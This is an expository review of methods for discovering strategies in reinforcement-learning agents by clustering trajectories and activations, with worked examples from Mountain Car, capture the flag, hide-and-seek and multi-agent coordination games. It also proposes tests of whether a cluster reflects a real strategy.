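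TRACLUS found 17 clusters in the original 64 dimensions and 42 in the reduced space. Both times it labeled many segments as noise, and the researchers assigned each one to the cluster whose nearest segments were closest to it on average. Forcing every segment into a cluster can hide unusual behavior. One of the 17 clusters contained at least three kinds of behavior: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. The 42 clusters were more specific, but some still seemed mixed. The researchers judged the difference from plots and present the benefit of PaCMAP as a hypothesis.

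They then looked closely at starting states where the car had barely enough or not quite enough energy to reach the goal directly. Two episodes looked suspicious:

| Starting position and velocity | What the policy did | Change | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35, 0.028 | Accelerated right as if to climb, then turned back | Accelerate fully left for the first step | 17 | 22 |
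| −0.7, 0 | Started in a cluster where the car switches its direction of acceleration | Accelerate fully right for the first three steps | 37 | 41 |

One change made the car arrive five steps sooner, and the other four. The task is deterministic, so luck can't explain the improvement. This is better evidence than an interpretation of a plot, but the researchers report only one starting state for each change. The tests also don't show that clustering was necessary, since trying different first actions from all 100 starts might have revealed the same faults. Remman and Lekkas concede that domain knowledge alone could have been enough to find the faults in such a simple task. Mountain Car's state has only two numbers, so an analyst can see every trajectory in one plot.

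### What activations add

The Mountain Car policy has no memory, so its activations depend only on the car's position and velocity. Clustering the activations changes which situations count as similar, but adds no information about the car's situation. Two states with nearly the same position and velocity can have very different activations if the network responds to them differently. This could be useful near the boundary between states where the car drives straight up the hill and states where it backs up first.

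Activations can add more information if the policy has a memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained simple linear models to estimate a foraging agent's position relative to its starting point from its activations. The estimates were better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. This information could separate two visits to the same junction when the agent came from different places. But the estimates were no better than chance for agents that hadn't received extra training to predict their own position.

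Activations can also differ in ways that don't affect the action. Suppose a network calculates its action from one weighted sum of 64 activations. Any change that leaves the sum the same also leaves the action the same, and there are 63 independent ways to make such a change. Clustering by Euclidean distance gives these changes the same weight as changes that alter the action.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, show how common such differences can be. They converted the continuous memory of trained networks into a limited number of memory states, then merged states whenever doing so didn't change the actions that followed from the observations. In one version of a test called Tracker, where the agent needs both memory and observations to follow a hidden mode, merging reduced 91 memory states to 10. Clustering the original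 states could have separated many that had identical effects.

Still, some analysts may want to keep these differences. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) argues that such merging can combine states with different meanings and make a policy harder to understand. For example, an agent may stand still because it is waiting for the ally or for time to run out. Somebody studying how the network works would want to separate these two cases, but somebody counting strategies should first check whether the agent ever acts differently in them.

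### Movement phases of foraging agents

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also clustered the foraging agents' movement, without using activations. They measured step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven steps, then used software for studying animal movement to sort the results into short-, medium- and long-range movement states. They fitted decision trees to find out what predicted switches between states. The main predictors included the agent's food level, the presence of predators, the number of nearby cows (which the agents eat) and the agent's uncertainty about its own position.

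Short-range movement tended to occur near food. Medium-range movement often coincided with predators, which the researchers interpret as the agent escaping or looking around. The descriptions contained no information about food or predators, so these links are more informative than the scenario differences in the StarCraft clusters, where the analysts had included the conditions themselves. But the researchers illustrate the three states with part of a single episode and don't say how often each coincided with food or predators.

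The seven-step window also limits what the states can represent. Agents first explored in widening loops around their starting point and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. Either phase could contain all three kinds of movement, so the states alone wouldn't separate exploring from returning.

The researchers analyzed 7,978 choices that five agents made about where to return. The agents preferred places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid places where they had met more predators. This analysis came closer to explaining a strategy than the movement states did, but the researchers had to decide beforehand that returning to food was worth studying.

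### Behavior Graphs

Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, combine fixed windows with cuts at changes of cluster. Their method summarizes recordings of robots that learned from human demonstrations:

1. Record the output of the part of the policy that processes observations, at every step.
2. Average these outputs over sliding windows.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions with UMAP, another method that tries to keep neighbors together, and group the windows with k-means.
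4. Join consecutive windows from the same cluster into one segment.
5. Draw a graph with a node for each cluster and edges that show how often the robot moves from one to another, or ends in success or failure.

A vision-language model then captions each node based on sample images. The user can click a node to watch the episodes that passed through it.

To test the segments, Bauer and colleagues compared them with boundaries based on when the robot opened or closed its gripper. A segment counted as correct only if it overlapped enough with a real one: the part they shared had to be at least 75% of the total time they covered. The table gives the average F1 scores for three tasks. It compares the policy's own outputs with readings of the robot's body position and with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model:

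| Description | No reduction | Principal components | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body position | 0.093 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| Policy outputs | 0.264 | 0.254 | 0.160 |
| DINOv3 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.169 |

The policy's outputs scored highest on average, which supports the idea that activations can be a good basis for finding behaviors. But this advantage disappeared with UMAP, the reduction method the researchers chose because its graphs were easiest to read. All the scores were low. They may understate the quality of the segments, because gripper movements are only a rough guide to where a behavior begins, but they give little reason to trust the exact boundaries.

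The clusters did better in another test, in which the researchers used their usual order and duration to estimate how far a robot had progressed through its task. Across 43 datasets, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.945 with the true order of the steps, compared with 0.769 for a neural network that used the same policy outputs. The clusters seem to capture the stages of a task fairly well, even if their boundaries are imprecise.

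In a user study, 18 people examined 60 episodes of each of three real robot tasks and decided which new demonstrations would most improve the policy. For the first two tasks, they got either a graph or a video browser. For the third, they could choose, and 16 chose the graph. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated time pressure 26 points lower and effort 23 points lower with the graph than with videos.

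Participants made about equally good decisions with the graphs and the videos. The researchers had already retrained the policy with 30 extra demonstrations for each option, so they could measure how far each choice fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 0.9 percentage points larger with the graph, with an uncertainty range from 6.1 points smaller to 8.5 points larger. In the cooking task, none of the options made a significant difference. The graphs saved effort, but the study doesn't show that they revealed anything people would have missed in the videos. Participants also chose from a fixed set of options, which is easier than noticing a behavior that nobody has listed.

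The graphs still have the junction problem, because each edge depends only on the current cluster. Bauer and colleagues suggest using a tree instead, where each node represents the whole path so far. This keeps different orders apart, but the tree grows with every new order, so by default the program removes branches that account for less than 2% of episodes. With 60 episodes, this removes any path that the robot took only once, since one episode is 1.7% of the total.

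## Self-play populations and teams

In self-play, a policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself, or against other policies that are also learning. Suppose the guard in the guarded-goal game learns too. The agent can lure the guard into the side room until the guard learns to stay at the goal, and then the agent needs another plan. An analyst with recordings from all of training would see the luring appear and then disappear, but would have to look at the guard's behavior to find out why.

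A team's strategy may not be visible in any one agent's trajectory. When two agents surround a guard by approaching from opposite sides, neither agent's path looks unusual on its own. The analyst therefore has to choose whether to cluster the trajectories of individual agents, of the whole team, or both.

### Behaviors in capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two players try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A tagged player drops the flag and restarts from its own base after a delay. Each game lasts five minutes (4,500 steps), and the maps vary from game to game.

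The researchers looked for behaviors without labeling any in advance:

1. For each version of the agent they wanted to study, they recorded 1,000 games in which two copies of it played against two scripted bots of medium skill.
2. They cut the games into two-second segments of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no features from one player's point of view, such as which room it was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag.
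3. They trained a variational autoencoder to compress each segment from 1,680 values to 128. This is a pair of networks, one that turns a segment into a range of possible short descriptions and one that rebuilds the segment from a description drawn from that range.
4. They fitted a mixture model with 32 groups to 400,000 compressed segments.

The clusters included camping in the home base, waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, following a teammate and moving through empty rooms. Another cluster consisted of waiting to re-enter the game after a tag, which the rules force players to do. Because that isn't a strategy, and because the researchers chose the number of clusters, the 32 clusters can't be a count of the agents' strategies.

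Following a teammate was recognizable because the features included the distance to the other players and whether the teammate was visible. If the features had covered only rooms and flags, it might have looked like ordinary navigation. But each segment describes the game from one player's position. If one player defends the base while the other attacks, their segments fall into different clusters, and the analyst has to compare their labels for the same moment to notice that they have divided the work.

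### Changes in the mix of behaviors

Counting how often each cluster occurs gives a profile of an agent, which Jaderberg and colleagues call a behavioral fingerprint. They compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,q_k}}$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of segments that two agents spend in cluster $k$. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the agents have no cluster in common. It gives a lot of weight to behavior that is new. With two clusters, a change from 50% to 51% in one of them produces a distance of 0.007, while a change from 0% to 1% produces a distance of 0.071, ten times as much. (This helps only if the new behavior has a cluster of its own.)

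By this measure, the agents played most like humans after 200,000 training games and less like them by the end of training, at about 450,000 games.

Jaderberg and colleagues found that the frequencies of individual behaviors rose and fell during training. Agents learned early on to wait in the opponents' base. Following a teammate became very common about midway through training, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent again toward the end. Each agent had its own adjustable rewards for events in the game, and by that time the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag had doubled. The larger penalty may explain the return to defense, but the only evidence is that the two changes happened together.

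Recordings of only the final agents would have shown very little teammate following. The fingerprints also describe only how agents play against the scripted bots. In training, the agents played against one another and may have used tactics that a medium-skill bot does not bring out.

### Joint and individual behavior

Omidshafiei and colleagues developed the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA), a method that describes the group and its members at the same time. For each episode, neural networks use the recorded states and actions to infer a joint latent variable $z_\omega$ for the whole group and a local latent variable $z_\alpha^i$ for each agent $i$. Each variable is a list of numbers, called "latent" because it isn't in the recordings. In the model, the joint variable influences the local ones, and each agent chooses its actions based on the state and its own local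 variable.

Training maximizes

$$\begin{aligned}J=\;&\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)\Big]\\&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q(z_\alpha^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\alpha^i\mid z_\omega)\big)\Big]\\&-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The first line rewards the model for giving a high probability to the actions the agents took. In the other two lines, $q$ is the model's distribution for a variable given the episode $\tau$, $p$ is its distribution before the episode is taken into account, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two differ. The second line compares each agent's local variable with the prediction from the joint variable. The third compares the joint variable with a mixture of bell curves, which encourages episodes to form distinct groups. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of these two penalties.

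Suppose one agent goes to region A and another to region B. Their local variables can predict their actions well only if the first contains something like "going to A" and the second something like "going to B". The second line of the formula then penalizes a joint variable that ignores this combination, because it would predict the local variables poorly.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this in a small coordination game with two agents. At every step, both agents receive the reward for the pair of regions they are in:

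| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 in A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 in B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 elsewhere** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data contained 20,000 trajectories from 50 training runs. Each agent had learned to go to region A in some runs and region B in others, so four joint behaviors were possible. MOHBA found three main joint clusters: both agents in A, the first in A and the second in B, and the first in B and the second in A. The fourth possibility, both agents in B, earns nothing and was not among them.

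Looking at the agents separately would hide this. If the three rewarded combinations were equally common, each agent would go to B in a third of the runs. If the agents chose independently, both would then go to B in a ninth of the runs, but they never do.

With two agents that have two behaviors each, an analyst could also get the answer by clustering each agent separately and counting the combinations in a two-by-two table. Counting becomes less practical as teams grow, because five agents with four behaviors each have 1,024 possible combinations, and most would have few episodes or none.

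The two levels can also show which agent caused a change. In one training run, the pair settled on a joint behavior, but in another it repeatedly switched between two joint clusters. The local variables showed that in the second run agent 0 behaved consistently while agent 1 kept switching behaviors. Agent 0 was presumably in A, where either choice by agent 1 earns the full reward, so the reward curve might not have shown the switching.

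### Where the hierarchy helps

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler models. One was an LSTM, a network with memory, which they trained to predict each next action and whose final memory served as the description of an episode. The other was a variational autoencoder with a joint variable but no local ones. Action-prediction loss measures the error in reproducing the agents' actions. Intra-cluster distance is the average distance between a trajectory and the mean trajectory of its cluster. Lower is better for both:

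| Task and measure | LSTM | Variational autoencoder | MOHBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing, action loss | 4.8 ± 0.1 | 6.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.1 |
| Hill climbing, cluster distance | 0.47 ± 0.19 | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.17 ± 0.13 |
| Coordination game, action loss | 2.9 ± 0.1 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 2.4 ± 0.3 |
| Coordination game, cluster distance | 0.34 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.10 |

MOHBA's clusters were almost exactly as tight as those of the model without local variables, but it reproduced actions better, with a loss 81% lower in hill climbing and 52% lower in the coordination game. This is perhaps not surprising, since MOHBA gives each agent's predicted policy a description of that agent. For an analyst who only wants to group similar team episodes, the simpler model would apparently work about as well, at least on tasks like these.

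The joint variable kept a fair amount of information about each episode. For the hill-climbing task, the researchers sorted episodes into five equal-sized classes by how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only the joint variable picked the right class 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For classes based on total return, it was right 61% of the time.

The local variables were more useful in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where one agent controlled the back leg and another the front leg. The researchers picked two gaits from different joint clusters, one with the body arched up and one with it arched down. The back leg's local variables were close together for both gaits, while the front leg's were far apart. Aligned images of the robot's body confirmed that the back leg moved similarly in both gaits and that the difference was in the front leg. The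 local variables thus gave a more specific explanation than a joint cluster alone can, though the evidence comes from a few selected episodes.

### Discovering strategies in hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known case of self-play producing strategies that surprised its designers. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders receive 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of an episode, and neither team gets this reward during that time. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they get no reward for doing so.

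Each new strategy by one team put pressure on the other to respond:

| Strategy | Appears after about | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Start of training | Hiders flee and seekers pursue |
| Fort building | 25 million episodes | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts |
| Ramp defense | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
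| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Surf defense | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Box surfing works because agents can push themselves along even when they aren't touching the floor. If a seeker stands on a box and holds on to it, the box moves with it. The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last stage, but two more followed.

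Reward did not reliably indicate these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defense, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many objects they locked. These statistics reflect some of the stages well. For example, when hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers were released. But box surfing only slightly increased box movement, and the total distance doesn't show whether a seeker dragged the box or rode on it. Someone who didn't already know about box surfing would have had little reason to look for it in the box movement data.

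According to Omidshafiei and colleagues, the researchers found by inspecting trajectories that agents were exploiting the physics engine. The agents surfed on boxes and exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation, and some hiders ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. In a related game, where hiders had to protect food from seekers, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

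These discoveries did not require a clustering algorithm. They were probably easier to make because self-play can turn a successful trick into a team's usual way of playing, so almost any recording from the right checkpoint would show it. An exploit that agents used in one episode out of a thousand would be much harder to find by watching. Baker and colleagues expect this kind of qualitative observation to become impractical as environments grow.

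The strategies that agents learned also depended on the training environment. With one agent per team and random walls, all six stages appeared. Without the walls, only two appeared, and hiders learned to run away using boxes as movable shields. A list of strategies from one version of the game may therefore be incomplete for another.

### Testing MOHBA on hide-and-seek

Omidshafiei and colleagues later used hide-and-seek to check whether MOHBA could recover behaviors that people had already identified. They took four saved policies that OpenAI had labeled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They ran each for 100 episodes with two hiders and two seekers, mixed the episodes and trained MOHBA on them without the labels.

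The clusters matched the labels well in plots, both for the group and for single agents. The seekers' running and chasing was especially distinct. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defense than ramp use was, even though ramp use came between the two in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defense. If so, where a seeker's episode falls in the plot depends partly on what the hiders did. An analyst who looked only at the seekers might mistake a new hider defense for a new seeker strategy.

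The test was fairly easy in that each checkpoint supplied a quarter of the episodes, so no behavior was rare. The labels also apply to whole checkpoints, and an episode from the "ramp use" checkpoint needn't contain a successful use of a ramp. The selected checkpoints stopped at ramp defense, so they left out box surfing, the strategy that surprised the original researchers. MOHBA separated four known and equally common stages of training, which is useful evidence that it works on a complicated game, but the experiment didn't test whether it would draw attention to a few episodes of box surfing among thousands of ordinary ones.

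### Grouping policies by whom they beat

All these methods group behavior by what agents do, but in a competitive game an analyst may also want to know which strategies work against which others. A habit that is harmless against most opponents can be disastrous against one who has noticed it. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to play against a pair of their agents on a single complex map. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently by charting the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

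Nash clustering groups policies by their results against one another. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, define it using the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides have the same options, an equilibrium is a mix of policies that doesn't lose on average to any policy. The algorithm finds this mix, puts every policy that has a positive share in it into the first cluster, removes those policies and repeats the process with the rest:

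$$N_{i+1}=\mathrm{supp}\Big(\mathrm{Nash}\big(P\,\big|\,\Pi\setminus\textstyle\bigcup_{j\le i}N_j\big)\Big)$$

$P$ is the table of average results for every pair of policies, $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and $\mathrm{supp}$ gives the set of policies with a positive share. If several equilibria exist, choosing the one with the most even shares makes the clusters unique.

Take six policies for rock-paper-scissors. Three of them always play the same move: Rock, Paper or Scissors. The other three are careless versions that do the same but forget to move in 10% of rounds, which counts as a loss. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The careful policies then have these average results against the careless ones:

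| | Careless Rock | Careless Paper | Careless Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Scissors | −0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Equal mix of all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The careful policies form a cycle in which Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. An equal mix of the three breaks even against each of them and earns 0.1 against every careless policy. Any mix that includes a careless policy therefore loses to this equal mix on average, so the careful policies form the first cluster. Once they are removed, the careless policies, which form the same kind of cycle, become the second cluster.

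Clustering by behavior instead gives three pairs, each with a careful and a careless version of the same strategy. If we describe each policy by how often it plays each move and how often it forgets, Rock and Careless Rock are only 0.14 apart, while Rock and Paper are 1.41 apart. Both results are correct, since Nash clustering separates the stronger set of policies from the weaker one rather than separating styles of play.

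A policy in the first cluster needn't beat every policy in the second. For example, Careless Paper earns 0.8 per round against Rock. Czarnecki and colleagues prove only that an earlier cluster, playing the best mix of its policies, does at least as well as a later one. A cluster's position in the order therefore indicates its strength, and its size indicates how many policies balance one another at about that strength.

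They applied the method to several real games, using about 1,000 players per game, mostly search algorithms of different strengths. The clusters tended to be largest among players of middling strength and smaller among the strongest and weakest. An analyst who studies only the best policies in a population may therefore see fewer styles than the population contains.

Nash clustering can't replace a description of behavior, though. Two policies that get the same results by going around opposite sides of a wall have identical rows in the table, so the algorithm treats them alike. It also needs results for every pair of policies, which means 499,500 pairs for 1,000 policies. The clusters also depend on which policies are in the population. Adding one policy that beats all the others would make it the entire first cluster and move every other policy down one cluster.

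### Cycles during training

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2022) studied both the behavior of agents and their results in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They trained agents on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds. In one form of training, the agent always played against its current self, while in another it played against opponents drawn with equal probability from all its earlier versions.

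To see how the agent's behavior changed during training, the researchers placed all the training episodes on a two-dimensional map, with similar episodes close together. They added episodes from simple Rock, Paper and Scissors players as landmarks, divided training into 20 periods and marked the median episode of each. When the agent faced past versions of itself from the whole of training, its play moved toward each landmark in turn. It first played like Rock, then shifted toward Paper as versions that played Rock accumulated among its opponents. When it always played against its current self, it moved around the map erratically.

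The researchers also saved copies of the policy during training and had them play one another. When the policy trained against its current self, each copy usually beat the one just before it but alternately won and lost against older ones. The agent kept learning to beat its latest opponent and forgetting how to beat earlier ones. In Connect Four, where skill matters more, the same training produced slow progress, and later copies won an average of 53% of games against earlier ones.

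The map would be difficult to read without the landmarks, and Hernandez and colleagues consider it most suitable for simple, deterministic games. Each win rate comes from only 30 games, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. A pattern across many checkpoints is therefore more reliable than any single result. The maps and the win rates also came from different training runs, so a turn on the map can't be matched to a particular win or loss. Matching them would require episodes and results from the same checkpoints.

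## Testing whether a cluster is a strategy

A grouping is easy to check when the data include known strategies, such as players that always choose Rock or Paper. Most analysts have no such reference, and a clustering algorithm will divide almost any set of episodes into groups. The six tests below can help them decide whether to call a group a strategy. The tests are ordered roughly by effort. The early ones mostly reuse the recorded episodes, while the later ones need new viewers or changes to the agent or its environment.

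### Recluster resampled episodes

A grouping that depends on a few particular episodes probably doesn't reflect how the agent plays. To check for this, the analyst draws two random samples, each with 80% of the episodes, clusters both with the same settings, and compares the results for the episodes in both samples. With 900 episodes, the samples share 576 on average. Repeating this about 50 times gives an average and a range for how well the clusterings agree. The analyst should keep episodes from the same start together when sampling, because near-copies can make a grouping look more stable than it is.

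The numbers that an algorithm gives to clusters are arbitrary, so the comparison uses pairs of episodes instead. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two groupings agree that a pair belongs together, corrected for chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

$A$ is the number of pairs of episodes that share a cluster in the first grouping, $B$ is the number in the second, and $S$ is the number that share a cluster in both. $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance, given $n$ episodes and clusters of these sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

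Suppose two groupings cover the same ten episodes of the guarded-goal game. The first has five direct attacks, three attacks with the ally and two episodes of waiting. The second moves one direct attack to the ally group. Then $A=10+3+1=14$, $B=6+6+1=13$ and $S=6+3+1=10$. There are 45 pairs, so $E=14\times13/45=4.04$ and the index is $(10-4.04)/(13.5-4.04)=0.63$. Without the correction for chance, the agreement is higher, at 38 of the 45 pairs, or 84%.

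A grouping fails this test if the index is often close to 0. But the index can be high even when a small cluster disappears. Suppose one sample gives clusters of 495, 495 and 10 episodes, and the other splits the 10 evenly between the two large clusters. The index is still 0.98. The analyst should therefore also check how many members of each cluster stay together.

A low index doesn't always mean that the agent has no distinct strategies. The index would also be low if the algorithm alternated between two of the equally valid groupings that Hu and colleagues describe. The results would then fall into two sets that agree well internally but not with each other. A stable grouping can still be meaningless. If episode lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 50 steps, k-means with two groups will split them near 30 every time, although the lengths have no gap there.

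### Change the number of groups

The analyst next repeats the clustering with slightly more or fewer groups, or with a tighter and a looser cut. A group that represents a strategy should stay mostly intact or split into recognizable variants. If its members scatter among several other groups when $k$ goes from four to five, the original group was probably a product of the choice of $k$.

Hierarchical clustering needs a different check because a looser cut can only merge clusters and a tighter one can only split them. Clusters therefore always split cleanly, whether or not they are distinct strategies. A better check is how far the cut can move before the cluster disappears. With the four unscaled episodes from the earlier example, average linkage keeps the two attacks together in a separate cluster at any cut between 6 and 31, but the ally and waiting episodes form their own cluster only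 between 20 and 31.

### Predict the cluster from the start

Clusters may reflect the situations an agent started in instead of what it did, as some of the StarCraft II clusters seemed to. To test this, the analyst trains a simple classifier to predict an episode's cluster from its starting state alone, then compares its accuracy on starts it hasn't seen with the accuracy of always guessing the largest cluster. That guess would be right for 27% of the StarCraft expert's episodes and 59% of the trained agent's, so a classifier with 60% accuracy would be far above the baseline for the expert but only one percentage point above it for the trained agent.

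If the classifier does no better than the baseline, the recorded starting conditions probably don't explain the clusters, but luck still might. For example, when chance decides fights, the starting state can't predict which ones the agent loses, but a cluster of trajectories with lost fights isn't a strategy unless the agent behaved differently before those fights.

High accuracy may mean that the agent adapts its strategy to the situation, for example by fetching the ally whenever there is one. It may also mean that the situation shapes the episode whatever the agent does. An agent that starts next to the goal, for instance, will tend to have a short episode under almost any policy. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the start determines the whole episode, so a good enough classifier could predict any set of clusters.

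To test whether clusters reflect the starts rather than strategies, the analyst can run a second agent from the same starts and assign each of its episodes to the nearest existing cluster. If the two agents' episodes from the same starts fall in the same clusters, the clusters probably describe the starts. The second agent should act at random or play in a way that the analyst knows to be different, because two well-trained agents may match by having learned the same rule.

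Hu and colleagues consider this a general weakness of ordinary clustering methods. They warn that applying k-means or a mixture model to states and actions often produces clusters that reflect the environment or task more than the policy.

### Compare with a random agent or shuffled data

The analyst can also cluster a random agent's episodes on their own, using the same settings, and look for groups that resemble the trained agent's. For instance, both agents will probably have a group of episodes that run out of time. The trained agent may still have a reason to wait, but the group's existence doesn't show that it does.

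To test whether the features are related, the analyst shuffles each column of the table of episode descriptions separately. Every feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others. If 500 episodes have the description (10, 0) and 500 have (30, 4), shuffling leaves about 250 of each and creates about 250 each of (10, 4) and (30, 0). Two groups then fit the shuffled data much worse than the real data. If the features were unrelated, the real grouping would have a 1 in 100 chance of getting a higher Calinski-Harabasz score than all of 99 shuffled copies.

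A clustering fails the test if shuffled copies of the data score as well as the real data. Real groups can fail too, if a single feature separates them. An analyst could also shuffle the steps within each episode, but this creates impossible trajectories in which the agent jumps from room to room. Nearly any real behavior would look orderly compared with these, so passing this version is weak evidence of distinct strategies.

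### Ask people who don't know the clusters

People can usually name a cluster after watching five of its episodes. The name is stronger evidence of a shared strategy if it also fits episodes that weren't used to choose it. To test this, one person should describe each cluster from a few episodes, and other people should match unseen episodes, shown in random order, to the descriptions or to "none of these".

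With four equally common clusters, a viewer who picks descriptions at random for 20 episodes gets about 5 right and has only a 1.4% chance of getting 10 or more. If viewers disagree with one another, the descriptions are probably too vague. If they agree with one another but not with the clusters, the agent may have recognizable behaviors that the algorithm grouped differently. Labeled checkpoints, like those from the hide-and-seek experiment, can replace the viewers if the labels apply to individual episodes.

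### Change the behavior

People can recognize a behavior and still be wrong about its purpose. The last test is to predict the effect of a change, then make the change. If the agent fetches the ally in order to win the fight, blocking the side room should reduce its win rate from 90% to 80%. With 200 episodes of each kind, a difference of that size would usually be detectable. If the agent still wins 90% of its fights, the explanation is wrong.

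A control is important here, because almost any disturbance can make an agent worse. For example, blocking an unused room of the same size should have no effect. In the Mountain Car study, changing the first few actions made the car arrive sooner. This improvement was more convincing than a decline would have been, because random interference seldom helps a competent policy.

### Removing a cluster from the training data

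Retraining is a more drastic way to change behavior. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tried to explain an agent's decisions by finding the training trajectories responsible for them. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The idea is that if removing some trajectories makes the agent choose differently in a certain state, those trajectories taught it the original choice. Retraining for every possible set of trajectories would take far too long, so the researchers clustered the trajectories and removed one cluster at a time:

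1. A sequence encoder, a neural network for ordered data, turns every observation, action and reward into a list of numbers. The average of these lists is the trajectory's embedding.
2. X-means groups the embeddings. It is a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. A program combines the embeddings into one summary of the whole dataset, and makes a similar summary of the data without each cluster.
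4. For each cluster, a new policy learns from the remaining data under otherwise identical conditions.
5. To explain a decision, the program finds the new policies whose actions differ most from the original action. If several tie, it picks the cluster whose removal changed the dataset summary least.

The researchers applied this to 60 trajectories in a grid world with goals and lava, 717 in the submarine game Seaquest and 1,000 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They cut the Seaquest trajectories into pieces of 30 steps and the HalfCheetah ones into pieces of 25, partly because those lengths gave good clusters. X-means found 10 clusters in the grid world, 8 in Seaquest and 10 in HalfCheetah. The researchers named some of them, for example "falling into the lava", "filling in oxygen" and "taking long forward strides". They named another "mid-grid journey to the goal", which partly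 describes where the trajectory begins, so that cluster would be a good candidate for the starting-state test.

In the grid world, the clearest effect came from removing the "mid-grid journey" cluster, which reduced the estimated return from 0.306 to 0.286. None of the other removals reduced it below 0.298. The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. With all the data, the estimated return was 86.0. Four of the eight clusters show the problem:

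| Removed cluster | Estimated return | States where the action changed | Change in dataset summary | Share of decisions attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 4, filling oxygen | 58.2 | 90% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5, submarine bursts | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7, fighting with head out | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |

Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's estimated return matched or exceeded those of all the retrained policies, which suggests that every cluster contains useful behavior. But in their own figures, removing cluster 5 or 7 in Seaquest, or any of three clusters in HalfCheetah, raised the estimate. The method attributed most Seaquest decisions to clusters 5 and 7. It attributed only 3% to cluster 3, even though removing that cluster almost eliminated the estimated return.

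The last step of the method probably explains much of this. Clusters 5 and 7 have the smallest effects on the dataset summary, so the method selects them whenever several policies tie. Ties must be common in Seaquest, because an action is either the same as the original or different.

The retrained policies also chose a different action from the original policy in 90 to 94% of states, whichever cluster was removed. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two policies that chose at random would differ in about 94% of states. Retraining seems to have changed nearly all of the policy's choices, perhaps because several actions are often about equally good. The results don't include a comparison with policies retrained after removing a random set of trajectories of the same size, so they can't show that removing a particular cluster caused a particular change.

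The researchers found similar attributions when they trained Seaquest policies with a second algorithm, and take this as a sign of reliability. But the dataset summaries are the same for both algorithms, so the tie-breaking rule favors the same clusters. The disagreement rates in their tables also match to four decimal places in all eight rows. That is very unlikely for separately trained policies, so one column may be a copy of the other.

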